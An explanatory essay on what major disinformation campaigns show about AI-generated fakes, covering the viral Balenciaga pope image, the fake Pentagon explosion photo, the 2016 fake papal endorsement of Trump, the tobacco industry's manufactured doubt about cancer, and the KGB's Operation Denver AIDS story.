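# What consequential disinformation campaigns teach about AI-generated fakes

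## The fake photographs of the pope, and how to judge what a falsehood does

Disinformation means false or misleading claims that people spread while knowing, or not caring, that they mislead. Misinformation means such claims spread in good faith, as when someone forwards a bogus cure to a sick friend. Governments, companies and political movements practised disinformation long before computers, and some of their campaigns contributed to wars, killings and epidemics. In the 2020s public worry moved to synthetic media, which are images, audio, video or text made or altered with AI. A deepfake is a synthetic image, recording or video that falsely but realistically portrays a real person or event. In March 2023 a great many people mistook a deepfake of Pope Francis in a long white puffer jacket for a real photograph.

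Pablo Xavier, a construction worker in Chicago, made the pictures. He told an interviewer that he had been on mushrooms and trying to think of something funny, according to TheWrap's *Creator of Viral Pope Photo in Puffer Jacket Was Tripping on Mushrooms*. He asked Midjourney, a program that turns written descriptions into images, for the pope in a Balenciaga coat walking the streets of Rome or Paris. He posted the results to a Facebook group called AI Art Universe and then to Reddit's forum for Midjourney users, under the title "The Pope Drip" ("drip" is slang for stylish clothes).

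Anyone in those two places could tell from the setting what they were looking at. The Reddit post got a little over 700 upvotes in two days, according to Know Your Meme's *Pope in White Puffer Jacket / Pope Francis Drip*. The picture reached the general public through Leonardo Alpuche, a content creator in Mexico, who tweeted one of the same four images on 25 March with nothing to indicate where it came from. Alpuche told Hyperallergic, for its article *AI-Generated “Dope Francis” Fools the Internet*, that he meant it as a joke and had noticed that nobody had shared it on Twitter yet. His tweet got more than 178,000 likes.

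Whether to call this disinformation is a fair question. Xavier posted his work among people who knew it was AI art, so he deceived nobody. Alpuche knew the picture was fake and found it hilarious that others did not, which just about meets the definition. The people who passed it on in earnest were spreading misinformation. No one involved was running an influence operation, which is an organised effort to change what a public or its leaders believe or do, usually with the sponsor hidden. (Such an operation need not contain a false statement at all. In a hack-and-leak, someone steals genuine documents and releases them to do political damage.)

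The model Chrissy Teigen believed the picture and told her 12.9 million followers that she had not given the jacket a second thought. Mahadevan (2023), whose job is teaching people to spot misinformation online, believed it too. He scrolled past the pope's mangled hand and later mentioned the jacket to his wife. The only figure on how many people believed the image comes from a poll he reports by Hank Green, a science influencer, in which nearly half of 240,000 users had fallen for it.

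The poll drew a huge number of responses, but the sample is poor because people chose whether to answer, and only those whom one science presenter's posts happened to reach could do so. They were also recalling their reaction to a picture they now knew was fake, and some will have remembered themselves as sharper, or more amusingly gullible, than they were. We therefore can't generalize "nearly half" to Twitter users, let alone to the public. Still, the poll makes it very likely that at least a hundred thousand people believed the picture was real.

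Few people checked whether the picture of the pope was real. Days earlier, Midjourney images of Donald Trump under arrest had spread on the same networks but fooled far fewer people, partly because they were cruder, with bad proportions and the wrong number of fingers. Mahadevan also points out that the other side's fact-checkers respond at once to a false picture of a politician, whereas nobody had a reason to fight about a coat, and sharing the picture seemed harmless. Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies interviewed for SBS's *‘Balenciaga Pope’ might not have been real. But its impact is*, likewise thought people lowered their guard because the picture was trivial.

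Mike Caulfield, a misinformation researcher at the University of Washington, gives the most useful explanation in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Ethics of Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Public Figures*. If the police had really arrested Trump, every newspaper and network would have covered it, so a reader who saw the image and no coverage had good grounds for doubt. Nobody would expect newspapers to report on the pope's coat, so the lack of coverage was no evidence either way. People instead asked themselves whether Francis might wear such a thing, and answered "maybe". The Irish Times' *Pope Francis puffer jacket image suggests we are in trouble* adds that people who thought of Francis as the cool pope believed the image, while those who remembered how plainly he dressed did not. It also notes that anyone skilled with Photoshop could have made the picture in half an hour.

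### Reach, belief, behaviour, outcome

A falsehood can have effects at four levels: reach (who saw it), belief (who accepted it), behaviour (who acted on it) and institutional outcome (a war, law, verdict or policy that followed). A campaign is consequential if there is credible evidence that it affected behaviour or an institutional outcome, not just because it had a big audience.

The pope pictures did very well on reach, since millions of Twitter users saw them, and well on belief, but they had no meaningful effect on behaviour that the coverage could show. People joked, made their own versions and passed the picture on. Some complained online about the Church's spending and cited the jacket as proof, which upset Xavier, who was raised Catholic. All of this is behaviour in a thin sense, but forwarding a post is how a falsehood gains reach, and counting it as an effect on behaviour would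 make every viral falsehood consequential. A Catholic who stopped giving money to the parish because of the jacket would count, but the coverage turned up no such person. Among institutions, Twitter labelled Alpuche's tweet, and lawmakers later took up labelling as a remedy.

Fakes can also make people doubt genuine photographs. Lisa Given, who studies information behaviour at RMIT University in Melbourne, told SBS that on the day she saw the pope image she also saw a photograph of the Australian prime minister and Barack Obama with umbrellas, and wondered whether that was fake too. It was genuine. Her doubt did no harm, but a guilty person could exploit the same doubt. The liar's dividend is the advantage such a person gains when the existence of fakes makes real evidence easier to dismiss.

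### The Pentagon explosion that never happened

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside an office building spread on Twitter with the claim that it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. Experts thought it was probably AI-generated. It had first appeared on a Facebook account that also posted material from the conspiracy movement QAnon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). On Twitter, the Russian state network RT, the financial site ZeroHedge and an account called Bloomberg Feed repeated it. Bloomberg Feed had no connection with Bloomberg News but had a blue check mark, which had once meant that Twitter had verified who was behind an account. By then, Twitter gave the mark to anybody who paid a monthly fee, as Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023) explains. Two tweets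 sent at 10:09 drew over half a million views within a few hours, according to Business Today's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion sends jitters through stock markets* (2023).

Just after ten o'clock the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3%. It recovered within minutes, after the Arlington fire department announced that there had been no explosion.

The case that the picture caused the fall in share prices rests on timing. Snopes, the fact-checking site, said only that it may have, and that the market "happened to" fall 0.26% in the four minutes after one prominent account tweeted the claim. Traders were also nervous that morning about other things, chiefly the chance that the US government would default on its debt. But MarketBeat's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market* (2023), an Associated Press fact check, records that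 prices of Treasury bonds and gold began to climb at the same time, as they tend to when investors are frightened. Shares then rebounded as word spread that the image was a hoax. Together, these movements are fairly good circumstantial evidence that the picture had a real but very small effect.

The effect may also have involved little belief. Adam Kobeissi, who edits a market newsletter, told the Associated Press that many such moves come from automated trading, in which software trades on headlines within milliseconds. Where people have allowed software to act on unverified text, a falsehood that reaches it can change behaviour without anyone believing it.

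A fake that moved share prices technically meets the definition of consequential, but it is an extremely small example, so a record of an effect should include its size and duration as well as its level. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Pentagon Explosion Image Triggers Stock Market Crash* (2023), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, describes a panic that cost millions of dollars. Prices fell 0.3% and recovered the same morning, which is not a crash. Anyone who judges AI's dangers by entries like this one will get them badly wrong.

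The path of the image, from an obscure Facebook account to a supposed Bloomberg feed and a state broadcaster, resembles information laundering, in which a claim passes through a chain of outlets or experts until nobody can see its origin and it looks independently confirmed. Nobody has shown that anyone planned it here, and the laundering failed almost at once because the claim was so easy to check. Nick Waters of Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, pointed out that the fence melted into the crowd barriers and that there were no witnesses or other pictures. The last point is Caulfield's test again, because many people would have posted photographs of a real explosion at the Pentagon.

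### A papal endorsement in plain text

Francis had featured in a bigger falsehood seven years before, and it needed no AI. In July 2016 a website called WTOE 5 News, which had the look of a local television station's site, ran an invented statement in which the pope endorsed Donald Trump for president. The site's own "about" page called it a fantasy news website. Evon (2016), in *Did Pope Francis Shock World by Endorsing Donald Trump for President?*, debunked the story on 10 July. (PolitiFact's Sanders (2025) dates the story to 21 October, which cannot be when it began, since the debunking is three months older.)

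The debunking did not stop the story. On 26 September the Facebook page of another site, Ending the Fed, posted it, and it kept circulating there until the election. *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2017) describes the site's owner as a 24-year-old Romanian who said he wanted to help Trump. Here too, a story that its source had labelled as fantasy reached a mass audience without the label, though this time the person who passed it on had a political aim.

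Cigelske (2016), in *Can Tracking Virality With Crowdtangle Help Facebook Combat Fake News?*, reports that the story drew more than 960,000 likes, comments and shares on Facebook, the figure that made it famous. That was the most for any election story, real or fake, in the last three months of the campaign. The count came from BuzzFeed News, which found that the 20 best-performing false stories drew 8.7 million engagements, while the 20 best from 19 major news sites drew 7.4 million. The top mainstream story, from the Washington Post, had 876,000.

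Researchers from the Comparative National Elections Project, writing in The Conversation, reported that about 10% of the 1,600 Americans they surveyed in December 2016 believed Pope Francis had endorsed Trump. When the polling company Ipsos (2016) asked 330 people how accurate the headline was, 28% chose "very accurate". That figure is less alarming because few people had come across the story. Fortune (2016) reported that only 16% of those surveyed remembered it.

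Even the 16% is probably too high. Allcott and Gentzkow surveyed 1,208 adults after the election and showed each one 15 headlines, including some made up for the survey. About 15% of respondents recalled seeing the fake stories that had circulated, and about 14% recalled seeing the ones made up for the survey. Roughly 8% said they had both seen and believed each kind. People seem to assume they have seen a headline if it is plausible. The difference between the two recall rates, 1.2 percentage points before rounding, is the better measure of how many people actually remembered the fake stories.

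The average fake headline in the survey had 386,000 Facebook shares, so each million shares corresponds to a chance of about 0.03 that a given adult saw the story and remembered it. The false stories in their database had 38 million shares in total, which works out to 1.14 remembered stories per adult. They put the papal endorsement at over a million shares. At the average rate, about 3% of adults would have remembered it, well below 16%. This estimate is rough, since some stories are easier to remember than others, but it gives an idea of how much of the apparent audience may be false recall.

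Nobody has shown that the story changed votes. The Conversation's researchers came closest to arguing that it did. They asked 585 people who had voted for Barack Obama in 2012 about the papal endorsement and two false claims about Hillary Clinton. Clinton received votes from 89% of those who believed none of the three claims and 17% of those who believed two or three. The link remained when the researchers controlled for party, ideology, views on the economy and feelings towards both candidates. They concede that it doesn't prove cause, because a person who had already turned against Clinton might agree with such claims afterwards to justify the choice. Only 8% of the former Obama voters, fewer than 50 people, believed the papal story.

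Allcott and Gentzkow estimate the effect by comparing fake articles with television advertisements. A study they cite found that one extra advertisement shifts vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points. If a fake article were about as persuasive, all the fake news in their database would have moved the result by hundredths of a point, much less than Trump's margins in the decisive states. They admit that the comparison is weak, because a papal endorsement would be far more surprising than anything in a campaign advertisement and so should have more effect on someone who believed it. A small effect remains possible. The institutional change that followed was a response to alarm about fake news in general. Facebook hired outside fact-checkers after the election, and Meta, its parent company, dropped the programme in 2025.

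### Why view counts are weak evidence

All three fakes became famous because of their high engagement figures, which mean less than they appear to. The figures combine people who believed a claim, people who doubted it and people who were in on the joke. A like from someone who admired the fake counts the same as a like from someone who thought it was real. According to Full Fact's *Viral pictures of Pope Francis wearing puffer jacket are AI-generated*, many of the posts that shared the pope pictures stated outright that they were not real.

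Engagement also doesn't measure how many people read a story. BuzzFeed's reporters warned that the mainstream sites had probably had more traffic to their top stories than the hoax sites had to theirs. Their comparison also depended on its start date. Earlier in 2016 a Huffington Post blog about Trump drew 2.2 million engagements and a CBS News story 1.7 million, so the papal hoax was the biggest story of the last three months but far from the biggest of the year. The result also depends on what counts as fake. *The scale of Facebook’s problem depends upon how ‘fake news’ is classified*, which repeats the exercise for 2020, makes this point in its title. Marcy Wheeler, who writes the blog emptywheel (2016), noticed in the Ipsos poll that people had retained less of the most-shared fake news than of real news with fewer engagements.

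Counts of how many people saw fake news also have to be compared with everything else people read and watch. Duncan Watts and his colleagues found that deliberately false or misleading news took up 0.15% of the time Americans spend on television, games, social media and other media, according to New Scientist's *There probably isn’t as much fake news in the media*. In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler used the browsing records of 2,525 people from the last weeks of the campaign. They estimate that 44% of American adults visited at least one untrustworthy site, but that such sites made up only about 6% of the articles people read on news topics. The fifth of the public whose reading was already the most conservative made 62% of the visits. A pro-Trump hoax that gets most of its views from committed Trump supporters reaches few people whose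 minds it could change.

A falsehood can be dangerous even with a small audience. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans Believe Fake News Is Sowing Confusion* (2016) recounts how, in late 2016, a man from North Carolina took a gun into a Washington pizza restaurant because he had read online that it was hiding a child prostitution ring. The "pizzagate" stories affected behaviour through a single reader, and a view counter could not have distinguished him from the others who saw the same stories and did not act on them.

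### How researchers establish an effect

The clearest way to learn what a message does is to choose at random who receives it and compare them with people who don't. Political scientists have often done this with ordinary campaigning, but nobody can do it with incitement to murder. Guess and colleagues cite an analysis of 49 such field experiments in which the average effect of campaign contact was zero. That is a reason to be sceptical at first of claims that any single post had a large effect, though a canvasser's leaflet is very different from years of propaganda.

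A natural experiment uses an accident of circumstance in place of random assignment. For example, hills may block a radio signal for reasons unconnected with the politics of the villages behind them, so a researcher can compare villages that received a broadcast with similar ones that did not. When the accident is unrelated to everything else that matters, this is the best evidence of effects on behaviour that anyone is likely to get. But hills also affect roads, trade and policing, and the researcher has to rule those out. The comparison also shows only how much more happened where the signal was good, not whether the event as a whole would have happened without the broadcasts.

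A shock at a known moment can serve a similar purpose. In *Fake News*, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner began with articles on financial websites that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, had prosecuted as fake, so they did not have to guess which were false. Trading and price volatility rose with fake news about a company. They also treated news of the investigation as a shock to investors' awareness and compared behaviour before and after it. This is much stronger evidence than a single dip one morning in May, and it makes the Pentagon episode easier to believe.

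Surveys are the only direct way to measure belief, but researchers using them have to allow for false memory, as Allcott and Gentzkow did with their invented headlines, and for the ways volunteers may differ from other people. Surveys are also poor at establishing cause, because a correlation between believing a story and voting a certain way looks the same whether the belief led to the vote, the vote led to the belief, or an older loyalty led to both. Browsing records don't depend on memory, but they don't settle cause either. Guess and colleagues could rule out only very large effects on turnout and vote choice, so their work doesn't prove there was no effect.

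Archives and court disclosure can establish who sponsored a disinformation campaign, what the sponsors knew to be false and what they hoped to achieve, all of which a survey of the public would miss. Files opened after the Cold War document some of the Soviet bloc intelligence services' "active measures", their term for covert influence work such as forgeries and planted stories. In a lawsuit, a court can force a company to hand over memos it never meant outsiders to read. These sources are much weaker evidence of whether a campaign worked. An officer reporting to headquarters has a strong incentive to claim success, and a company's plan to confuse the public does not show whether the public was confused.

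Institutional outcomes, such as wars and laws, are the hardest to attribute to a falsehood, because each happens once and there is no otherwise identical country without the lie to compare. Researchers have to rely on records of what the decision-makers read, what they said to one another and how they justified the decision. They also have to judge what the decision-makers would have done without the lie, and people who agree about the records can still disagree about that.

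Why did some falsehoods help cause wars, killings and epidemics, while others that millions of people saw changed almost nothing? And can newer AI systems supply what the harmless ones lacked?

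## The tobacco companies' campaign to cast doubt on cancer research

By the early 1950s, American cigarette makers had good reason to fear medical research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, two surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and an article in a leading medical journal confirmed the link in 1950. On 14 December 1953, Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, gathered the heads of the biggest cigarette companies at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response with Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm. The campaign that began there lasted more than forty years. It is probably the best documented case of manufactured doubt, in which people who dislike a scientific finding pay to make it look less settled than it is.

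### From the Plaza Hotel to "Doubt is our product"

The executives agreed from the start not to advertise any brand as safer than its rivals. The firm's planning memo ruled out any claim that a filter or a special tobacco made a cigarette "less likely to cause you-know-what", according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the appeal ruling in the federal government's later case against the companies. Advertising one cigarette as safer would have conceded that the others were dangerous. John Hill, who ran the firm, also persuaded the executives that funding science would serve them better than shunning it.

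On 4 January 1954 the companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, the companies claimed that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, and that there was no proof that smoking was one. They promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", under a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity".

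It is debatable whether the companies were lying in January 1954. An industry lawyer later recalled that many executives had expected the accusation to prove false. Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who ruled against the companies in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), accepted that scientists reached no consensus until 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes disease. But she also found that the companies had recognised the link in their own documents in the 1950s. They kept repeating their 1954 message into the 1990s, long after honest disagreement had become impossible.

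The promised body was the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. Hill & Knowlton ran it from the floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building. In 1959 the scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, listed the committee's research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. Little testified in a 1960 lawsuit that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke, and he gave as the reason that nobody had proved smoke caused cancer. Over about forty years the industry announced more than $300 million of spending on such work, and cited the total as a sign that it took the question seriously.

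Much of the research the council funded was real science by honest people. In a 1989 survey of researchers it funded, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health, and the great majority believed that smoking caused serious disease. A large programme of respectable research implied that nobody yet had the answer, so the companies didn't need these scientists to lie.

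The council also funded "special projects" designed to produce favourable results and expert witnesses for lawsuits. By the 1970s the industry was secretly paying social scientists to generate controversies about the benefits of smoking, according to *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes*. The companies could also draw on another industry's experience. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes that in 1954 the committee hired Robert Hockett, who had been scientific director of a similar foundation set up by the sugar industry.

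The campaign's most famous sentence, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 proposal at Brown & Williamson, one of the smaller companies. The proposal called doubt the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and a way of "establishing a controversy". SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* explains that the author was probably a brand marketing supervisor, and that the plan was to print defensive text about smoking and disease in cigarette advertisements. It was not the industry's master plan, though people often quote the line as if it were. One of the proposal's stated aims was to rid the public of the "false conviction" that smoking causes cancer, so the marketing staff may have believed what they were saying.

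A 1972 memo from the Tobacco Institute, the companies' lobbying body, is better evidence of what the industry as a whole was doing. Fred Panzer, a vice president there, wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry's strategy had included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He thought this had worked in the courts and in politics but was failing with the public, who needed another explanation of lung cancer. He suggested that smokers might differ from other people in ways that made them ill, or that the illnesses might have many causes.

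### What the companies knew

In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. Three years later his colleague Alan Rodgman wrote that cigarette smoke certainly contained several compounds of a type known to cause cancer. After visiting experts inside and outside the industry in the United States and Canada, a British American Tobacco scientist reported in 1958 that all but one of them believed smoking caused lung cancer.

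Scientists' reports do not prove what their employers believed, but other documents came from more senior staff. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote a memo to prepare colleagues for the Surgeon General's report. PBS treats the memo as evidence that top executives already knew of the danger. A company document from the same year contains the words "Nicotine is addictive", followed by the observation that the company was therefore selling an addictive drug. *Trust Us*, a collection of industry quotations compiled by the anti-smoking campaigners Hammond and Rowell, pairs this document with the testimony of seven chief executives who told Congress in 1994 that nicotine was not addictive.

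The later record is worse. William Farone, who joined Philip Morris in 1976 to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, testified that he never spoke to a scientist there who denied that smoking caused disease. The Tobacco Institute's head of public relations warned its president that their basic position left them open to the charge of using "false or misleading statements" to sell cigarettes. The companies did not change their public position, and twenty-eight years after Rodgman's paper, Reynolds was still telling newspaper readers that the link between smoking and disease was "an open controversy".

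The companies also knew better than most outsiders that "light" cigarettes were no safer. Smokers who switch to them draw harder, puff more often or cover the ventilation holes with their fingers, until they get their usual nicotine and the tar that comes with it. A British American Tobacco memo described this in 1978. But the companies sold light brands to worried smokers, some of whom were thinking of quitting. Here they did need customers to believe something false, that switching would help.

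### Why an open question was enough

For the rest of the campaign, the companies only needed to create doubt. A smoker who craves nicotine is looking for a reason to put off quitting, and disagreement among scientists is a good one. It is an equally good reason for a legislator who would rather not raise cigarette taxes. Doubt is also much easier to defend than a claim that cigarettes are harmless, which one solid study can refute. More research is always possible, so nobody can ever quite refute the statement that more is needed.

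Journalists spread much of the doubt through ordinary reporting. Reporters who wanted both sides of the story could phone a committee headed by a distinguished scientist. When the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow asked Little in 1955 what would happen if researchers found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes, Little promised to make it public immediately. Viewers could easily have concluded that nobody had found one. The first book the industry sponsored, in 1960, also received favourable news coverage.

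This was partial information laundering. The companies signed the Frank Statement, so readers knew who was paying, but they did not know that public relations men ran their research committee or that lawyers were involved in the research. The companies hid more when they turned to second-hand smoke, setting up the Center for Indoor Air Research to give their studies what the appeals court called "the appearance of independence".

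Caulfield's test, which exposes a faked arrest or explosion because no one else is reporting it, would have been useless against the tobacco campaign. Anyone who checked would have found plenty of coverage, with qualified people on both sides.

### How much difference it made

The evidence on what people believed is consistent with the campaign's aims. In January 1954, 41% of Americans told the pollster Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and by 1999 the figure was 92%. Smokers were slow to accept the danger. In a 1970 study for Reynolds, 68% of them either agreed that moderate smoking was safe or said they didn't know. But people had other reasons to underestimate the danger, which would have misled them even if the companies had kept quiet. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* points to the decades that pass between a first cigarette and most of the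 diseases, the feeling that something so common can't be very harmful, and examples such as an uncle who smoked until he was 85.

The National Cancer Institute, the government's main cancer research body, invited tobacco companies to help plan its search for a less hazardous cigarette. It assumed that they wanted to sell safer products, which it could hardly have believed if it had seen their files.

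Smoking fell slowly. In the mid-1960s, a little over four in ten American adults smoked. *Estimated Prevalence of Smoking and Smoking-Attributable Mortality Associated With Graphic Health Warnings*, a modelling study, puts the share at 20.5% in 2012 and 13.6% in 2022. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* argues that the companies' disinformation led to significant delays in addressing the harm. That is very plausible, but it is much harder to estimate how many years sooner smoking would have fallen if the companies had told the truth. The Frank Statement ran across the whole country, and radio and television reported it, so researchers have no unexposed population for comparison. Other countries are little help because the industry had sister organisations abroad.

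Models of tobacco policy give some idea of how much delay can raise smoking rates. One study estimates that introducing graphic warnings on packets in 2012 instead of 2022 would have lowered the smoking rate in 2022 from 13.6% to 12.3%. *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model*, which covers a whole set of policies, estimates that 13.6% of American men smoked cigarettes and used no other tobacco in 2017, and that 20.9% would have done so if policy had not changed after 1993. Higher prices account for most of the difference, and media campaigns for almost none.

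If that is right, the companies may have done more harm by holding back tobacco tax increases than by misleading individual smokers. However, the model begins in 1993, when most people had already heard that smoking was dangerous, so it can't show what a frank admission in 1954 would have done.

The graphic-warnings study projects 13.2 million American deaths from smoking between 2012 and 2100 under existing policies, but the companies' deception is responsible for only some of them. Many of those people would have smoked whatever the companies said, as about one adult in seven still did in 2022 after decades of printed warnings. The deaths caused by the deception are those that would not have happened if the companies had been honest, and their number can only be estimated.

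Even a small extra share would mean many deaths. One per cent of 13.2 million, for example, is 132,000 people, though the true share might be much higher or lower. It seems very likely that the campaign caused a large number of deaths, but any precise figure would be a guess.

### Exposure and punishment

Smokers began suing in the 1950s and had almost no success for forty years, mainly because jurors blamed them for their own habit. The companies also made each case as expensive as they could, according to HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*. In the 1990s, an anonymous source using the name "Mr. Butts" leaked a large set of Brown & Williamson's papers. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced the first scholarly articles about the papers.

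State governments also sued, and their lawsuits brought out far more documents. According to Hirschhorn, in *The Tobacco Industry Documents*, six million documents, totalling over 35 million pages, became public in 1998. That year the companies also signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, which closed the research council, the Tobacco Institute and the indoor air centre. The agreement was weaker than one the states had negotiated a year earlier, which needed an act of Congress. When the bill failed, the states lost the earlier deal's penalties of up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall fast enough, and its $2.5 billion a year for tobacco control.

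The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law aimed at organised crime. The Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that, before the trial, Judge Gladys Kessler fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven executives and officers had broken her order to preserve documents. The trial lasted nine months and included almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 Kessler ruled that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers about disease, addiction, light cigarettes, second-hand smoke and their marketing to the young. She also ruled that the government had failed to prove some of its allegations, including that the companies deliberately held back safer designs.

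The companies' main defence was that the public had known the risks all along, so no reasonable person would have believed their denials. Robert Proctor, a Stanford historian, summarised the courtroom version as "everyone knew but no one had proof" in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). This defence is hard to reconcile with forty years of advertising that the risks were an open question, and surveys of smokers also count against it. It is still a serious argument about the effect of the denials, but the appeals court did not have to settle it. The judges held that the government had to prove that the companies meant to deceive, and that they did so on a matter a reasonable buyer would think important. It did not have to show that anybody believed the lies or bought a cigarette because of them. The case therefore firmly establishes the deception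 but provides little evidence of its effect on smoking.

The companies also argued that federal regulators had approved the word "light", that nobody had shown that any particular executive intended to deceive, and that the Constitution protected much of what they had said. The appeals court rejected all three arguments in 2009. On free speech, the judges wrote that the companies would have had a better argument if their statements had been false "but not deliberately so". The internal documents were decisive in showing that the falsehoods were deliberate. R.J. Reynolds (2010) asked the Supreme Court to consider the free-speech question, but the Court declined to hear the case.

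The punishment was light for a fraud on this scale. Sebok (2006), in *A Judge Accepts a Claim Paralleling the Mafia and the Tobacco Industry*, wrote that the suit had ended "with a whimper, not a bang". The government had wanted the companies to hand over $280 billion of past profits, according to FindLaw's *The Federal Government's RICO Suit Against Big Tobacco*, but an appeals court held in 2005 that the law did not allow it. Government lawyers then asked for a $130 billion programme to help smokers quit, and later cut their total demand to $14.5 billion, as California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reports. Judge Kessler rejected this request. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar", made the companies keep their internal documents public for longer, and ordered them to publish corrective statements on five subjects, including addiction and second-hand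 smoke.

The corrections took another eleven years. The companies appealed repeatedly, and in 2017 they were still fighting over the wording of the preambles, according to Justia's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2017). The statements finally ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018 (American Lung Association, *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*), more than sixty years after the Frank Statement of 1954.

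## The Soviet story that the United States made AIDS

In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, spread a story that American military scientists had created the AIDS virus at Fort Detrick, an army base in Maryland. East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023) calls this arguably the most infamous disinformation campaign of the Cold War. The tobacco companies had signed their advertisement and hidden only how they ran their research, but the KGB had to hide its part completely. Few people outside the Soviet bloc would have believed a Soviet accusation against the American military.

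HIV descends from viruses that infect African apes and monkeys. According to Geissler and Sprinkle's *Disinformation squared*, the strain behind the worldwide epidemic passed from a chimpanzee to a human in Cameroon in about 1908 and reached the United States in about 1969. In the Soviet story, scientists at Fort Detrick built the virus in 1977. In 1983, researchers had only just identified the virus and did not yet know where it came from, so there was little evidence to contradict an invented explanation.

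### Suspicions that already existed

The KGB did not invent the idea that the American government was behind AIDS. The historian Douglas Selvage explains in The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* that some gay Americans were already accusing the government in 1983 of creating the disease to kill them. They had lived with decades of discrimination, and the Reagan administration was slow to respond as the deaths mounted. Similar theories spread among African Americans once it became clear that the disease was hitting them especially hard. Those theories had a real precedent in the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed the effects of syphilis on infected black sharecroppers from 1932 to 1972 without treating them effectively, even after penicillin had been shown to work.

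In Africa, the story appealed to a grievance against Western science. Leading Western researchers argued, correctly, that HIV had come from Africa, but the evidence was still thin, and many Africans took the argument as an attempt to blame them for the epidemic. That gave them good reason to welcome a theory that the virus came from Maryland.

Moscow had also made many such accusations before. The US State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) traces Soviet charges of American germ warfare back to the Korean War. In June 1985 Radio Moscow told African listeners that the CIA had spread dengue fever in Cuba and was helping South Africa develop a weapon that affected only non-white people. The Soviet Union had its own biological weapons programme, much larger than anything at Fort Detrick, and Washington had begun to complain about it publicly.

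### From New Delhi to Harare

In July 1983 the Patriot, a pro-Soviet daily in New Delhi, printed an anonymous letter under the headline "AIDS may invade India: Mystery disease caused by US experiments". The writer, supposedly a well-known American scientist, claimed that US government researchers had searched for dangerous viruses in Africa and Latin America, that experts at Fort Detrick had turned what they found into a new weapon, and that the next tests would take place in neighboring Pakistan. The Patriot sold only about 35,000 copies. A KGB defector later testified that the KGB had set up the paper in 1962 to publish disinformation.

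The letter was hard to track down. When a reporter asked for a copy in 1986, the editor did not produce one, and London's Sunday Telegraph wrote that the Patriot had never published it. The American embassy eventually obtained a copy, but its date was handwritten. The earliest conclusive evidence of a KGB campaign dates from two years after the letter.

That evidence is a telegram of 7 September 1985 from the KGB to Bulgarian state security, which the researcher Christopher Nehring found in an archive in Sofia. The Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*, by Selvage and Nehring, includes a translation. The KGB told the Bulgarians that it was using active measures to persuade people abroad that AIDS had come from secret Pentagon experiments that "spun out of control". It cited reports in the Indian press as facts. The stated purpose was to win favourable opinion for the Soviet Union. Nothing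 in the telegram suggests that the KGB wanted anyone to catch HIV or considered whether they might.

On 30 October 1985 Valentin Zapevalov told the story in Literaturnaya Gazeta, the weekly of the Soviet writers' union. He credited the "well-respected Indian newspaper Patriot", but left out that the paper's source was an anonymous letter and that the letter was more than two years old.

The story had no scientist behind it until Jakob Segal, a retired biophysicist in East Berlin, argued that someone had made HIV by splicing together visna, a sheep virus, and HTLV-I, a human virus that causes a rare leukaemia. Nobody could have done this in 1977, because scientists did not clone either virus until 1983. The genes of HIV also match neither virus. But the theory sounded technical, and few newspaper readers could have judged it. In late summer 1986 the leaders of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group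 of mostly poorer countries outside the two Cold War blocs, met in Harare, Zimbabwe. Journalists there came across a brochure by Segal and his wife Lilli called "AIDS: USA home-made evil, NOT out of AFRICA". Within weeks, newspapers across Africa and India had printed the theory.

A related story blamed American soldiers for spreading AIDS near their bases. Bulgarian and Czechoslovak agents helped with leaflets and local press stories. In May 1987 a forged press release appeared in West Berlin, in which the city's health senator supposedly announced that the US Army hospital had too many AIDS patients of its own to treat civilians. The forger had written "West Berlin" as one word, as East German officials did.

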